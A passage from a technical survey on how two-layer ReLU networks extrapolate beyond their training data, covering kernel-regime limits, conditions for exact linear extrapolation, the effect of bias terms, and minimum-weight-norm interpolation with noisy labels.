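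*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the kernel argument, which describes what gradient descent converges to, from the division into linear regions, which describes what the architecture can represent. Both lead to the same conclusion about curved targets, but only the kernel argument predicts which line the network will follow.

### Why the slope depends on the direction

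Moving out along v eventually activates the units whose weights have a positive inner product with v and deactivates those whose weights have a negative one. Opposite directions use entirely different units, and perpendicular directions share about half of theirs. The network's output can therefore rise in one direction and fall or stay level in another.

In the kernel formula, the final slope is

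a(v) = Σᵢ αᵢK((v, 0), (xᵢ, 1))

The slope at infinity along v is the fitted function's value at the vector (v, 0), which doesn't correspond to any input because every input has 1 as its last entry. The sum includes every training input, but the kernel gives less weight to those pointing nearly opposite to v.

Predictions along parallel lines have the same final slope. If the line starts at a point p instead of the origin, the same scaling argument shows that f(p + tv) is t times the fitted function at (v + p/t, 1/t). As t grows, this vector also approaches (v, 0), so p affects the intercept but not the slope. The point p also affects how soon the predictions become linear, because t has to be large compared with the length of p.

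### Which targets a ReLU network can match

If predictions become linear along each direction, the network can be right at all distances only when the true function also becomes linear. Xu and colleagues draw this conclusion and test it on several target functions.

Linear functions have the required form. So does the L1 norm, |x₁| + … + |x_d|, because moving t times as far from the origin along v multiplies the norm by t. It is not a linear function, but it is linear along every ray from the origin. In two dimensions, its slope is 1 along the first axis and about 1.41 along the diagonal. A two-layer network can represent it exactly with 2d hidden units, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). In the experiments, networks extrapolated linear targets well across many training settings, and they extrapolated the L1 norm well when the settings were suitable.

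The targets that failed were quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots, and each departs from a straight line in its own way:

- A quadratic function grows like t² along a ray, so the error of any straight line also grows like t².
- A cosine stays bounded but never stops turning. If the prediction has a nonzero slope, the error grows in proportion to t. If the slope is zero, the average squared error over a long stretch is still at least 1/2 for cos(2πx).
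- A square root flattens out, so its best match has slope zero. The error then still grows like √t, because the function has no upper limit.

Ziyin and colleagues note that the same obstacle applies to all periodic functions and to any activation function that approaches ReLU or tanh for large inputs.

A ReLU network can still fit a curve well inside the training range. Rocha and colleagues give the standard bound for approximating a curve with straight pieces. On a piece of width h, the error of the line joining its endpoints is at most h²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative. Adding folds reduces h and can make the error arbitrarily small. Beyond the last fold, however, a single straight piece continues indefinitely. If a network has learned x² up to x = 1 and continues along the tangent at x = 1, its error beyond that point is (x − 1)², which is 0.01 at x = 1.1 and 81 at x = 10.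 Whether this counts as a failure depends on how far out the test distribution P extends.

A network can also extrapolate incorrectly when the target is linear along each direction. In the three-point example, the labels come from |x|, which is linear in each direction, but minimizing the function norm gives a final slope of 0.795 instead of 1. The form of the target determines whether the architecture can represent a correct extrapolation, and the data and norm determine whether training finds it. The next section gives conditions under which training recovers a linear target exactly.

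In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, f(x) − f(−x) is always linear in x, as the previous section showed. With biases, this difference need not be linear at ordinary distances from the origin, but the biases' effect on the slope fades farther out, so a(v) − a(−v) is linear in v for every two-layer ReLU network.

The target r·cos(3φ) in the plane, where r is the distance from the origin and φ the angle, is exactly linear along every ray. Its slope is 1 in the directions 0, 120 and 240 degrees and −1 in the opposite directions, so a(v) − a(−v) equals 2 in all three. The three unit vectors add up to zero, so if a(v) − a(−v) were linear in v, its three values would also add up to zero, but they add up to 6. Therefore no two-layer network, however wide, can have the right slope in every direction. This restriction does not apply to networks with more hidden layers.

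### Distant data and a test point near the origin

The results so far concern training data around the origin and test points far away. Kim studies the reverse case, in which all the training inputs move infinitely far away in one direction and the test point stays near the origin. The distance between training and test inputs is again unlimited, but the two cases differ because shifting all the inputs together changes the kernel. Kim's main theorem is that the wide network becomes a "quadratic extrapolator" near the origin, meaning that its derivatives of third and higher order vanish.

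The one-dimensional kernel allows a direct check. Suppose there is a single training input s > 0 with label y. The minimum-norm function is then y·K(x, s)/K(s, s), so its shape is that of K(x, s). Dividing by s and letting s grow gives

K(x, s)/s → 1/π + x + (2/π)x·arctan x

Near zero, this limit has the expansion

1/π + x + (2/π)x² − (2/(3π))x⁴ + …

The expansion at the origin has no cubic term, so the quadratic approximation is very good nearby, with an error of about 0.00002 at x = 0.1. But the fourth derivative at the origin is −16/π, or about −5.1, so the function is not quadratic. At x = 1 the limit is 1.82 and the quadratic approximation is 1.95. At x = 3 the limit is 5.70 and the approximation is 9.05. As x increases further, the limit approaches the straight line 2x − 1/π, as it must by Theorem 1.

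With more than one training input, even the third derivative of the fitted function at the origin can be nonzero. An example is the pair of inputs s and s + 1 with labels 0 and 1. For large s, solving the two equations gives a second derivative of about 1/(πs) and a third derivative of about 2/s. Both shrink as s grows, as does the prediction, but the third derivative stays about six times as large as the second.

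Two steps in Kim's proof explain the discrepancy. The proof writes each derivative as an integral over the hidden weights, in which only units with zero bias contribute. Evaluating this integral requires differentiating the product of the trained coefficients and the normal density of the bias, but the proof differentiates the coefficients and leaves out the density. At zero, the density has zero slope but nonzero curvature, so in the example with one input the third derivative is zero but the fourth is not.

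The proof also replaces the matrix of kernel values with one whose entries are all equal, plus a small regularising term. This discards the differences between training inputs. In the example with two training inputs, those differences produce the third derivative.

The prediction near the origin is curved even though there are no data there, and a quadratic describes it well at distances much smaller than 1. With standard normal weights and biases, half of the hidden units fold within distance 1 of the origin along any line through it. These units are linear or zero on distant data, so training uses them to fit the labels, and their folds then bend the function near the origin. Along a line outwards from the same data, the function has very few folds and stays almost straight.

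The choice of origin can therefore matter a great deal in practice. Suppose the input is a calendar year and the data run from 2000 to 2020. With the raw years as input, fewer than two hidden units in a million fold within the range of the data, so a network of ordinary width in the kernel regime can fit little more than a straight line there. Subtracting 2010 first makes the data run from −10 to 10, and about 94% of the units fold in that range. According to *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, the most common practice is to shift and rescale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, which places the data where the folds are.

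The initialisation sets the scale of distance in all these results. Jin and Montúfar's formula for the curvature penalty depends on x only through xσ_w/σ_b, where σ_w and σ_b are the standard deviations of the initial weights and biases. Multiplying σ_b by 10 therefore spreads the folds over a region ten times as wide, so the predictions become straight about ten times as far out.

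## When a network extrapolates exactly

A very wide ReLU network's predictions continue in a straight line along each direction, but the three-point example showed that this line can have the wrong slope. Xu and colleagues prove two results about when the predictions are right everywhere. Both assume a linear target g(x) = β·x and a two-layer network trained with squared loss in the kernel regime. Their proof that predictions become linear includes bias terms, but their proof of the first exactness result omits them. With the usual random bias terms, the network no longer extrapolates exactly.

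### Pairs of opposite examples

By Lemma 1 of Xu and colleagues, the network learns f(x) = β·x for every x if the labels come from β·x and the training set contains d mutually perpendicular vectors and their negatives, where d is the number of input dimensions. In the plane, the four inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are enough to make the prediction right at any distance.

Xu and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers. As the section on wide networks explained, the learned function has the form

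f(x) = E[(b(w)·x + c(w)(w·x)) 1(w·x ≥ 0)]

and training minimises E[‖b(w)‖² + c(w)²] subject to fitting the data. The objective is convex and the constraints are linear in b and c, so any solution that meets the constraints and the Lagrange conditions is the global minimum. Those conditions are

b(w) = Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ 1(w·xᵢ ≥ 0) and c(w) = w·b(w)

with one multiplier λᵢ for each example. Now give the two members of a pair, e and −e, the multipliers λ and −λ. Almost every w activates exactly one of them, and the contribution to b(w) is λe in either case. So b(w) is the same vector for all w, and since the vectors e form a basis, some choice of multipliers makes it equal to β.

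The coefficients combine into q(w) = β + (w·β)w. The published proof mistakenly replaces (w·β)w with (w·w)β, which would make q(w) a multiple of β for every w. In more than one dimension, the two vectors usually point in different directions. For example, when β = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), they are (1, 1) and (2, 0). The lemma still holds because q(w) only has to be correct on average. Since q(w) = q(−w), the half-space w·x ≥ 0 contributes half the full average of q(w)·x, which is ½(β·x + β·x) = β·x.

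A shorter proof uses the kernel directly. This proof is new here, as are the repair of Theorem 2 and the worked examples in the rest of this section; none of them comes from the cited papers. If x makes an angle θ with e, it makes an angle π − θ with −e, so the kernel formula without bias terms gives

- K(x, e) = 2 x·e (1 − θ/π) + |x||e| sin θ/π
- K(x, −e) = −2 x·e (θ/π) + |x||e| sin θ/π

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

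K(x, e) − K(x, −e) = 2 x·e

which is exactly linear in x. A weighted sum of such differences can produce any linear function, including β·x. The minimum-norm interpolant is the only function that both fits the data and is a weighted sum of the kernel functions K(x, xᵢ). Since β·x does both, it is the function that training finds.

The argument also works under weaker conditions than the lemma states. The basis vectors need only be linearly independent, not perpendicular. The two members of a pair can lie at different distances from the origin, because K(x, −ce) = c·K(x, −e) for any c > 0. Adding examples whose labels also come from β·x does not change the result, since they can all receive weight zero. More than d pairs make the kernel matrix H singular, but the labels remain consistent and the minimum-norm problem still has a unique solution.

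Xu and colleagues checked the lemma numerically by running kernel regression with the exact two-layer kernel on 100 training sets that met its condition. The test loss was zero to machine precision every time. They warn that reproducing this requires a particular implementation of the kernel, because implementations differ in their settings and some settings, such as including bias terms, would spoil the result.

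A single network also keeps the part of its random initial function that the data do not correct. With the four training inputs above, this part has a standard deviation of about 0.33 per unit of distance along the diagonal. At a point 100 units out, where the target x₁ + x₂ equals 141, a single network's error would typically be about 33.

### Data in all directions

Real training sets rarely contain exact opposites, so in Theorem 2 Xu and colleagues assume that the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that every ray from the origin meets, such as a cube around the origin. As the number of examples grows, f(x) then converges in probability to β·x at every x. They later base part of their account of graph networks on this result.

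The published proof has a gap. It takes the limit of the inverse of a growing kernel matrix H without controlling H's smallest eigenvalue, which tends to zero as the data become dense. If two training inputs of length 1 are separated by a small angle θ, the smallest eigenvalue is at most about θ/π, however many other examples there are. The entries of H⁻¹ can therefore grow without bound, and a small error in the kernel values can greatly change the prediction.

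Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) showed experimentally, in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, that dense data in every direction are not enough to recover an arbitrary target. They placed 51 points around the unit circle, labelled the point at angle φ with cos(3φ), and fitted a two-layer network with 2,000 hidden units and no bias terms by training only its output weights. The network matched all 51 labels, but its output varied wildly between them, because a bias-free network cannot represent odd frequencies from 3 upwards and can only match them at the data points by combining even ones. Basri and colleagues trace this to very small eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, whose eigenvectors resemble these odd frequencies. A correct proof of Theorem 2 must therefore use the fact that the network can represent the target.

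The fix avoids the inverse matrix. Suppose the target g belongs to the function space of the kernel, and write it as g(x) = φ(x)·γ, where φ is the feature map and γ is the shortest coefficient vector that produces g. Let γₙ be the coefficient vector that training finds from n examples. It lies in the span of the training features φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ). Both g and the trained function φ(x)·γₙ fit the data, so γ − γₙ is perpendicular to every training feature. Therefore γₙ is the orthogonal projection of γ onto the span, and ‖γ − γₙ‖ is at most ‖γ‖.

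Now take any test point x and any training input xᵢ, and put c = |x|/|xᵢ|. Subtracting cφ(xᵢ) does not change the inner product with γ − γₙ, so

g(x) − f(x) = (φ(x) − cφ(xᵢ))·(γ − γₙ)

The vectors x and cxᵢ have the same length and differ only in direction. Bietti and Mairal prove a bound on how fast the features of this kernel can change, and inserting it gives

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ‖γ‖ · |x| · (√δ + 2δ)

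Here δ is the distance from x/|x| to the nearest training input, once the inputs are also rescaled to length 1. For a linear target, ‖γ‖ = |β|. If the support meets every ray, the sample comes arbitrarily close to every direction as it grows, so δ tends to zero and f(x) tends to g(x). The support does not need to be connected.

The same bound limits the part of a random initial function that remains after training, because the covariance of the initial function is one of the two terms that add up to K. The standard deviation of this remainder at x is at most |x|(√δ + 2δ). Dense directions therefore make individual networks accurate, as well as their average.

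When δ = 0.01, the bound allows an error of 12% of |β||x|. This bound is loose for a linear target, because γ also lies close to the span of the training features. Multiplying the two small factors gives an error of at most (|β₁| + … + |β_d|)·|x|·(√δ + 2δ)², or about 1.4% of the product of the first two factors. For a linear target, it is also enough for the training data to approach d independent directions and their opposites, rather than every direction, because those 2d features determine γ.

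In the proof, extrapolation works because both the target and a bias-free network scale with distance along any direction from the origin, so their values at distance 1,000 are 1,000 times their values at distance 1. The training data therefore only have to determine the network's predictions on the unit sphere, and the architecture extends them to larger distances. If the data cover all directions, determining those predictions only requires interpolating across small gaps.

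The argument also applies to nonlinear targets in the function space, such as the L1 norm |x₁| + |x₂| in two dimensions. The squared function norm is the sum of the target's squared Fourier coefficients on the unit circle, each divided by the kernel's eigenvalue at that frequency. For |cos φ|, both the coefficients and the eigenvalues shrink like 1/k² at frequency k, so the sum is finite. In three or more dimensions, the eigenvalues that Bietti and Mairal derive shrink faster, so the L1 norm has infinite function norm and the bound no longer applies to it.

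### What happens when a direction is missing

Take the target x₁ + x₂ and the training inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), with labels 1, −1 and 1. The only input missing from Lemma 1's set is (0, −1). The kernel matrix is

| | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 0)** | 2 | 0 | 1/π |
| **(−1, 0)** | 0 | 2 | 1/π |
| **(0, 1)** | 1/π | 1/π | 2 |

Solving for the coefficients gives 0.416, −0.584 and 0.527. At (0, −1), the kernel values with the three training inputs are 1/π, 1/π and 0, so the prediction is

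(0.416 − 0.584)/π ≈ −0.053

The true value is −1. At (0, −100) the network predicts −5.3 instead of −100. Ordinary linear regression would recover the target exactly from the same three examples, or even from two of them.

The network fails because opposite directions activate different hidden units, so the label at (0, 1) gives almost no information about (0, −1). The small prediction there comes from units that are also active at (1, 0) or (−1, 0).

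One more correctly labeled example anywhere on the missing ray, such as the input (0, −0.01) with label −0.01, makes the network exact on the entire plane. However, the network multiplies any error in that label by 100 at distance 1 and by 10,000 at distance 100.

Many examples on the wrong side help much less. Let the target be x₁, and let the training data fill the half-plane where x₁ is positive. The function max(0, −x₁) is zero on all of these data, so adding any multiple of it leaves the fit unchanged. Its squared norm is about 0.707 in two dimensions. Choosing the multiple that makes the total norm smallest gives the limit of infinitely many examples:

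f(x) = x₁ + 0.707·max(0, −x₁)

At (−1, 0) this function equals −0.293 instead of −1. In three or more dimensions, max(0, −x₁) has infinite function norm, so training cannot add it in the limit. Data that fill a half-space therefore do determine the target, so the condition in Theorem 2 is sufficient but not necessary. However, the result requires unlimited data, and a finite training set in many dimensions can leave large gaps between directions.

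The architecture in these examples can represent the target exactly, but the minimum-norm fit is still wrong when the data miss a direction. Rocha and colleagues therefore give only part of the explanation when they attribute ReLU networks' learning of linear targets to a piecewise-linear form that has the same structure as the target, rather than to a coincidence of optimisation.

### The effect of bias terms

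A network without bias terms cannot learn a simple offset. Trained on the target x + 1 at the inputs −1 and 1, where the labels are 0 and 2, it predicts 0 for every negative input and 2x for every positive one. At x = 10, it predicts 20 instead of 11. A two-layer network with bias terms can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, as *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) notes, so there is good reason to include them.

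Doing so costs the exactness of Lemma 1. Suppose that the bias terms start as standard normal numbers and train along with the other weights. Take the target x with the two training examples (−1, −1) and (1, 1), written as input and label. The kernel values are K(1, 1) = K(−1, −1) = 4 and K(1, −1) = 2/π, so by symmetry

f(x) = [K(x, 1) − K(x, −1)]/(4 − 2/π)

For x > 1 this works out as

f(x) = (1 + 4x(1 − arctan(x)/π) − 2/π)/(4 − 2/π)

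The network's slope tends to 2/(4 − 2/π), about 0.595, not 1. The network predicts 6.43 at x = 10 and 59.95 at x = 100. The fit is much better between the two examples, where the network predicts 0.527 at x = 0.5.

The reason is the constant 1 appended to each input to represent the bias. The inputs 1 and −1 become (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are perpendicular. The opposite of (1, 1) is (−1, −1), which no input can produce because the last entry is always 1. Inputs with a bias term are therefore never antipodal, so the identity K(x, e) − K(x, −e) = 2 x·e never applies to them exactly.

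It applies approximately when the training inputs are large, as the same calculation shows for examples at −R and R with labels −R and R:

| R | Angle between (R, 1) and (−R, 1) | Final slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 0.595 |
| 10 | 168.6° | 0.961 |
| 100 | 178.9° | 0.997 |

Rescaling the inputs can bring the network close to the right answer for a linear target. But most of the folds then lie near the middle of the data, leaving few to fit curves elsewhere.

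Dense data on a bounded interval do not restore exactness. Suppose the training set contains every point of the interval from −1 to 1, labelled by the target x. The function max(0, x − 1) is zero on the whole interval, so

f(x) = x − 0.353·max(0, x − 1)

fits all the data. Its squared function norm is at most 0.823, while that of the straight line x is 1. The straight line is therefore not the minimum-norm interpolant, and the network does not converge to it as examples accumulate. Bending the function towards zero outside the interval saves norm and costs nothing on the data.

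The same problem arises with more input dimensions. Adding a constant 1 to the end of each input places the directions of a bounded training region in a closed patch on one side of the sphere, and their opposites in a separate patch. There is then a smooth function that is zero on the training region and reduces the linear target's norm when subtracted from it. Theorem 2 assumes that the data cover every direction in the space the network receives, which is impossible when every input ends in 1.

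The failure depends on how the biases are initialized. Basri and colleagues say that initializing them to zero is common in practice. In the kernel regime, all the folds then remain at the origin, and for one-dimensional inputs the kernel is 2xx′ + 1 when x and x′ have the same sign and 0 when they have opposite signs. With the two examples at −1 and 1, the network learns (2x + 1)/3 for positive x, so its slope is 0.667. Adding the examples (−2, −2) and (2, 2) makes the network exact, because two points on each side determine both the slope and the offset.

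In d dimensions, 4d examples are sufficient if each of the 2d inputs in Lemma 1 appears at two different distances from the origin. Subtracting the features at one distance from those at the other removes the bias's contribution and leaves the bias-free features, to which the earlier proof applies. A network of this kind can extrapolate a linear target exactly, but it cannot fit a curve along a ray, as the previous section explained.

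### Experiments on the geometry of the training data

Xu and colleagues tested how missing directions affect trained networks, using linear targets and varying the depth, width, learning rate and batch size. In the "all" condition, the training inputs came from cubes that meet every direction from the origin. In "fix1", the first coordinate was the same number in every training example. Other conditions forced the first 1, 16 or 32 coordinates to be negative, and others forced them to be positive.

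Xu and colleagues measured error as the mean absolute percentage error, which averages the size of each error relative to the true value. They plot its distribution over the training settings on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1,000 and give no table of averages. They report small errors when the data covered all directions, but much larger ones when it covered only some, where the networks often failed to extrapolate well.

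Plots for two-dimensional inputs show the same pattern. Networks trained on a square or a circle around the origin continued the plane x₁ + x₂ correctly beyond the data. When one coordinate of the training data was constant or always positive, the predictions departed from the true plane.

The sign restrictions provide better evidence for the theory than the fixed coordinate does. Data with negative first coordinates still determine a linear function uniquely, so linear regression would succeed, and missing information cannot explain the ReLU network's failure. If the first coordinate never changes, even linear regression with an intercept cannot separate that coordinate's effect from the intercept. In a bias-free network, a coordinate fixed at 1 acts as a bias term, so "fix1" has the same geometry that prevented exact extrapolation above.

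The experiments support the claim that direction matters in networks of several depths and widths. They do not confirm that extrapolation is exact, since a slightly wrong slope can also produce small errors, as in the table for R = 100. They also do not show that the minimum function norm is the cause, because these networks had finite width and the theorem covers only two-layer networks in the kernel regime.

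Xu and colleagues also connect Theorem 2 with spurious correlations, which are associations in the training data that do not hold elsewhere. If a collection of training images shows camels only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing and the theorem's condition fails. They present this account as a complement to explanations based on causality. They add that the condition resembles the one for identifying a linear model but is stricter, because a ReLU network can represent many more functions.

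A small example shows the extra strictness. Let x₁ be 1 for a camel and −1 for a cow, let x₂ be 1 for desert and −1 for grass, and let the target be x₁, the animal. If camels appear only in deserts and cows only on grass, the training inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). By the argument for antipodal pairs, a bias-free network learns (x₁ + x₂)/2, which gives 0 instead of 1 for a camel on grass. Linear regression trained from zero weights gives the same answer, so this failure is not specific to ReLU networks.

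When the training data also include cows in the desert, with input (−1, 1) and label −1, linear regression recovers x₁ exactly and predicts 1 for a camel on grass. The three inputs are a rotated and enlarged version of the missing-direction example, and the ReLU network predicts 0.053. The background no longer determines the animal in the training data, but the network's prediction for the one missing combination is still close to 0, midway between the two labels.

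## How networks with the smallest weights extrapolate

In the kernel regime, the folds stay where the initialisation put them and training minimises the function norm. When the folds can move, the problem is instead to find a network with the smallest weights among all two-layer ReLU networks, of any width, that fit the data. Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. Training with weight decay solves this problem in the limit as the penalty shrinks to zero, provided it finds the global optimum, which it may not do.

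### The cost of a function

In a two-layer network with one-dimensional input, hidden unit i adds aᵢ·max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ) to the output. Let the network's cost be half the sum of aᵢ² + wᵢ² over the hidden units. The bias terms bᵢ and the output constant c cost nothing. Multiplying wᵢ and bᵢ by a positive number s and dividing aᵢ by s leaves the function unchanged, but the unit's cost becomes ½(aᵢ²/s² + s²wᵢ²). This is smallest when its two terms are equal, and it then equals |aᵢ||wᵢ|. For example, a unit with a = 8 and w = ½ costs about 32, while the same unit rescaled to a = w = 2 costs 4. Once every unit is balanced in this way, the whole network costs

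|a₁||w₁| + … + |aₘ||wₘ|

The product |aᵢ||wᵢ| also equals the size of the slope change at the unit's fold. The weight penalty of any network that computes f is therefore at least the total slope change, ∫|f″|, where each sharp fold contributes the size of its slope change.

The slopes at the two ends give another lower bound. A unit that is active to the right of its fold and changes the slope by r adds r to the final slope on the right, f′(+∞), and nothing to the final slope on the left, f′(−∞). If the unit is active to the left instead, it adds −r to f′(−∞) and nothing to f′(+∞). Either way, it changes the sum of the two final slopes by exactly its own cost, up or down, so the network costs at least |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|. Savarese and colleagues prove that the larger of the two bounds is the exact cost:

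max(∫|f″|, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|)

A network reaches this value by splitting each fold between right-facing and left-facing units in suitable proportions. If the sum of the final slopes is still too large, the network also needs pairs of units that add up to a straight line. The value is 2 for |x| because its slope changes by 2. It is also 2 for the straight line x, which never bends, because the network has to build it as max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

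The formula allows infinitely many hidden units, but some minimum-norm fit to N data points uses at most N + 1, so the minimization problem is the same for any network at least that wide.

Many theorists add a linear unit, a term proportional to x whose coefficient is left out of the penalty. The penalty on f is then just ∫|f″|, which is zero for straight lines. Adding this unit can change what the network predicts outside the data.

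### Beyond the outermost points

With the unpenalized linear unit, only bends add to the penalty. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all the fits with the smallest penalty. Each one continues the line through the last two points to the right of the data, and the line through the first two points to the left. The last two points fix the average slope between them, and any bend between or beyond them would add to the penalty without improving the fit.

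Hanin gives a rule for the gaps between data points, based on the straight segments that join neighbouring points. The rule depends on whether the slope increases or decreases from one segment to the next at each interior point. If it increases at both ends of a gap, the fit there is convex, and it lies on or below the segment across the gap and on or above the extensions of the two neighbouring segments. If the slope decreases at both ends, the fit is concave and these bounds are reversed. In every other gap the fit is straight.

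The line segments joining the values of x² at 0, 1, 2 and 3 have slopes 1, 3 and 5, so every minimum-norm fit follows y = x up to x = 1 and y = 5x − 6 from x = 2 onwards. The fits differ only between x = 1 and x = 2. At x = 1.5 they can predict anything from 1.5 to 2.5, and the true value is 2.25. At x = 10 they all predict 44, but the true value is 100.

Savarese and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in trained networks. They fitted ten points with a network of 20 hidden units and another of 100, using very weak weight decay. Both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35, but their functions were visibly different. A change of slope has the same cost whether it is spread over a gap or made all at once.

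Hanin also proves that a minimum-norm fit is never steeper than the function that generated the labels. So if that function's slope never exceeds L, the error at distance r beyond the data is at most 2Lr. This is about the best bound one could hope for without knowing more about the function, but it requires exact labels.

Without the free linear unit, the fit can flatten outside the data. Suppose the training set contains every point of the line y = x for x between −1 and 1. The straight line costs 2, but

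f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − 1

also fits all the data and costs only 1. It equals −1 everywhere to the left of the data. Its mirror image, 1 − max(0, 1 − x), costs the same and is flat on the right instead. Savarese and colleagues' formula shows that the cheapest fits are exactly those whose slope never increases as x moves away from the data in either direction and whose two final slopes are non-negative and add up to 1. At x = 10 they predict anything from 1 to 10. Adding more data between −1 and 1 cannot narrow this range, because the training set already contains every point there.

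Using only the two points (−1, −1) and (1, 1) gives the same set of fits. The table compares these fits with the one of smallest function norm, which has a final slope of 0.595, as derived in the previous section.

| What the fit minimises | Final slope on the left | Final slope on the right | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weights, with a free linear unit | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Squared weights, without a linear unit | p, between 0 and 1 | 1 − p | 1 to 10 |
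| Function norm, both layers trained | 0.595 | 0.595 | 6.43 |

The network extrapolates the target in the top row correctly because its designer exempted straight lines from the penalty, not because of the weight norm. Kernel regression with an unpenalised constant and linear term would return the same line, since the line would incur no penalty there either.

Whether the linear unit changes the smallest-weight fits depends on the labels. Let V be the total change of slope when straight segments join the data points, and let S be the absolute value of the sum of the two outermost slopes. If S is at most V, the smallest-weight fits are the same with and without the unit. This is always the case when the labels rise in one gap between neighboring points and fall in another. If S is larger than V, the sum of the two end slopes is smaller in absolute value by (S − V)/2 without the unit, and the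 reduction is shared between the two ends. For the four points on x², S is 6 and V is 4, so the end slopes sum to 1 less, and the prediction at x = 10 lies between 37 and 44.

The extra term matters for a clean linear trend, however many points it has, and linear trends are the main example in the theory of extrapolation. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, say that the term matters only in extreme cases, with very few points or an extreme slope. That is fair for noisy data, whose labels zigzag.

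### Noise at the edge of the data

Extrapolating along the line through the last two points is risky when the labels contain errors. Suppose the true function is zero and the last two inputs are 0.01 apart, with labels 0.1 and −0.1. The line through them has slope −20, so one unit beyond the last point the network predicts −20.1, even if all the other training points are accurate.

More data usually increases the error in the final slope. With n inputs spread over an interval of length 1, the last gap is about 1/n long, while the label errors stay the same size, so the slope error grows roughly in proportion to n. If the label errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the inputs are evenly spaced, the standard deviation of the final slope is about 14 with 100 points and about 141 with 1,000.

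The same noise can affect the function-norm fit quite differently. Suppose the only inputs are 1 and 1.01, with labels 0.1 and −0.1. If both layers train and the network starts at zero output, the kernel formulas from the section on wide networks give a final slope on the right of about −0.28. Moving the inputs even closer together barely changes this slope, because the fit has a corner at each data point and can drop steeply between the two points and then level off. If only the output weights train, the fit is smooth and keeps most of its steepness past the last point, so its final slope is about −15. In this example, the choice of layers to train matters more than the choice between the function norm and the weight norm.

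Joshi and colleagues study what noise does within the range of the data. They draw n inputs uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, add random noise to the labels and take the interpolant of smallest weight norm, with a free linear unit. They measure the error by the average of |f(x) − y|ᵖ over new examples, and the result depends on p:

- For p from 1 up to but not including 2, the error stays within a constant factor of the error that the true function itself makes on noisy labels, with probability tending to 1. They call this *tempered* overfitting. The factor grows like 1/(2 − p).
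- For p of 2 or more, which includes the usual squared error, they prove that with normally distributed noise the error grows beyond any limit as n increases. They call this *catastrophic*.

Narrow spikes cause the damage. Where the labels curve the same way at both ends of a gap, the fit may extend the neighbouring segments until they meet. If both neighbouring gaps are very short, noise makes those segments very steep, and the spike's height is roughly the length of the gap divided by the length of the longer neighbouring gap. The chance that both neighbouring gaps are shorter than a small fraction ε of the typical gap is of order ε², so the average of the height to the power p is finite only when p is below 2.

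A single short gap between training points at the edge of the data can make the error very large. The chance that this gap is shorter than ε is of order ε, so the average error over random training sets is infinite even for p = 1. Joshi and colleagues trace this to the two small intervals between the outermost training points and the ends of the range, where the fit follows a line with slope about 1 divided by the length of the outermost gap. Most training sets have no extremely short gap at the edge, so the error can be moderate with high probability even though its average is infinite.

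If the inputs lie on an evenly spaced grid, no gap is unusually short, so the overfitting is tempered for every p. A spike can reach at most about twice the height that the fit would have without it. This result applies to test inputs between 0 and 1. At a fixed distance outside that interval, the grid does not limit overfitting in this way, because the final slope still becomes steeper as n grows.

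Fitting the noise exactly causes the problem. Joshi and colleagues point out that, under mild assumptions, balancing training error against weight size instead of requiring a perfect fit recovers the true function within the range of the data as n grows.

### Penalising the bias terms

So far, the bias terms have cost nothing. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, include them in the penalty. Balancing a unit then gives it a cost of |a|√(w² + b²). Its fold is at t = −b/w, so this equals the change of slope |a||w| multiplied by √(1 + t²). With a free linear unit, which still costs nothing, the cost of a function becomes

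∫√(1 + x²)·|f″(x)| dx

A bend at x = 10 now costs about ten times as much as the same bend at the origin.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that this weighting makes the minimum-norm fit unique. For the four points on x², the unweighted norm is 4 whether the fit bends by 2 at both x = 1 and x = 2 or by 4 at x = 1.5. The weighted norms are about 7.30 and 7.21, so the fit with one fold has the smaller norm. They also prove that the minimum-norm fit has the fewest folds possible if no stretch of six or more consecutive points is convex or concave. A densely sampled curve such as x² violates this condition. When they generated 35 points on a convex curve at random, the minimum-norm fit rarely had the fewest folds.

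With the unpenalized linear unit, the fit still extrapolates along the outermost segments under the new penalty, so noise at the edge does as much harm as before. Joshi and colleagues prove their theorems for this penalty. Their upper bounds also hold for every minimum-penalty fit when the biases are unpenalized, and their lower bounds hold for at least one of those fits.

Without the linear unit, penalising the biases can decide between fits that cost the same before. For the points (−1, −1) and (1, 1), the formula in Boursier and Flammarion's appendix gives

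f(x) = ½·max(0, x + 1) − ½·max(0, 1 − x)

as the only cheapest fit for a network with no constant c. It equals x between the points and has slope ½ on both sides, so it predicts 5.5 at x = 10. Its cost is √2, compared with 2 for the straight line.

Boursier and Flammarion call the free linear unit benign because networks trained with and without it had the same pattern of folds in their experiments. Their evidence concerns the number and position of folds on a small dataset. It does not carry over to extrapolation, because the final slope in the two-point example is 1 with the unit and ½ without it.

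### Several input dimensions

With more than one input, a hidden unit folds the function along a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs, a plane for three and a higher-dimensional flat surface for more. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* calculates how large a network's weights must be to represent a given function, without counting the biases or a linear unit. For a finite network whose units all have input weight vectors of length 1 and fold along different hyperplanes, this minimum size is the sum of the absolute output weights.

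For a general function, the paper uses the Radon transform, which replaces a function by its integrals over all hyperplanes and is the basis of computed tomography. The cost of a smooth function that decays fast enough is, in odd dimension d, a constant times

∫|∂ᵇ⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ R f|

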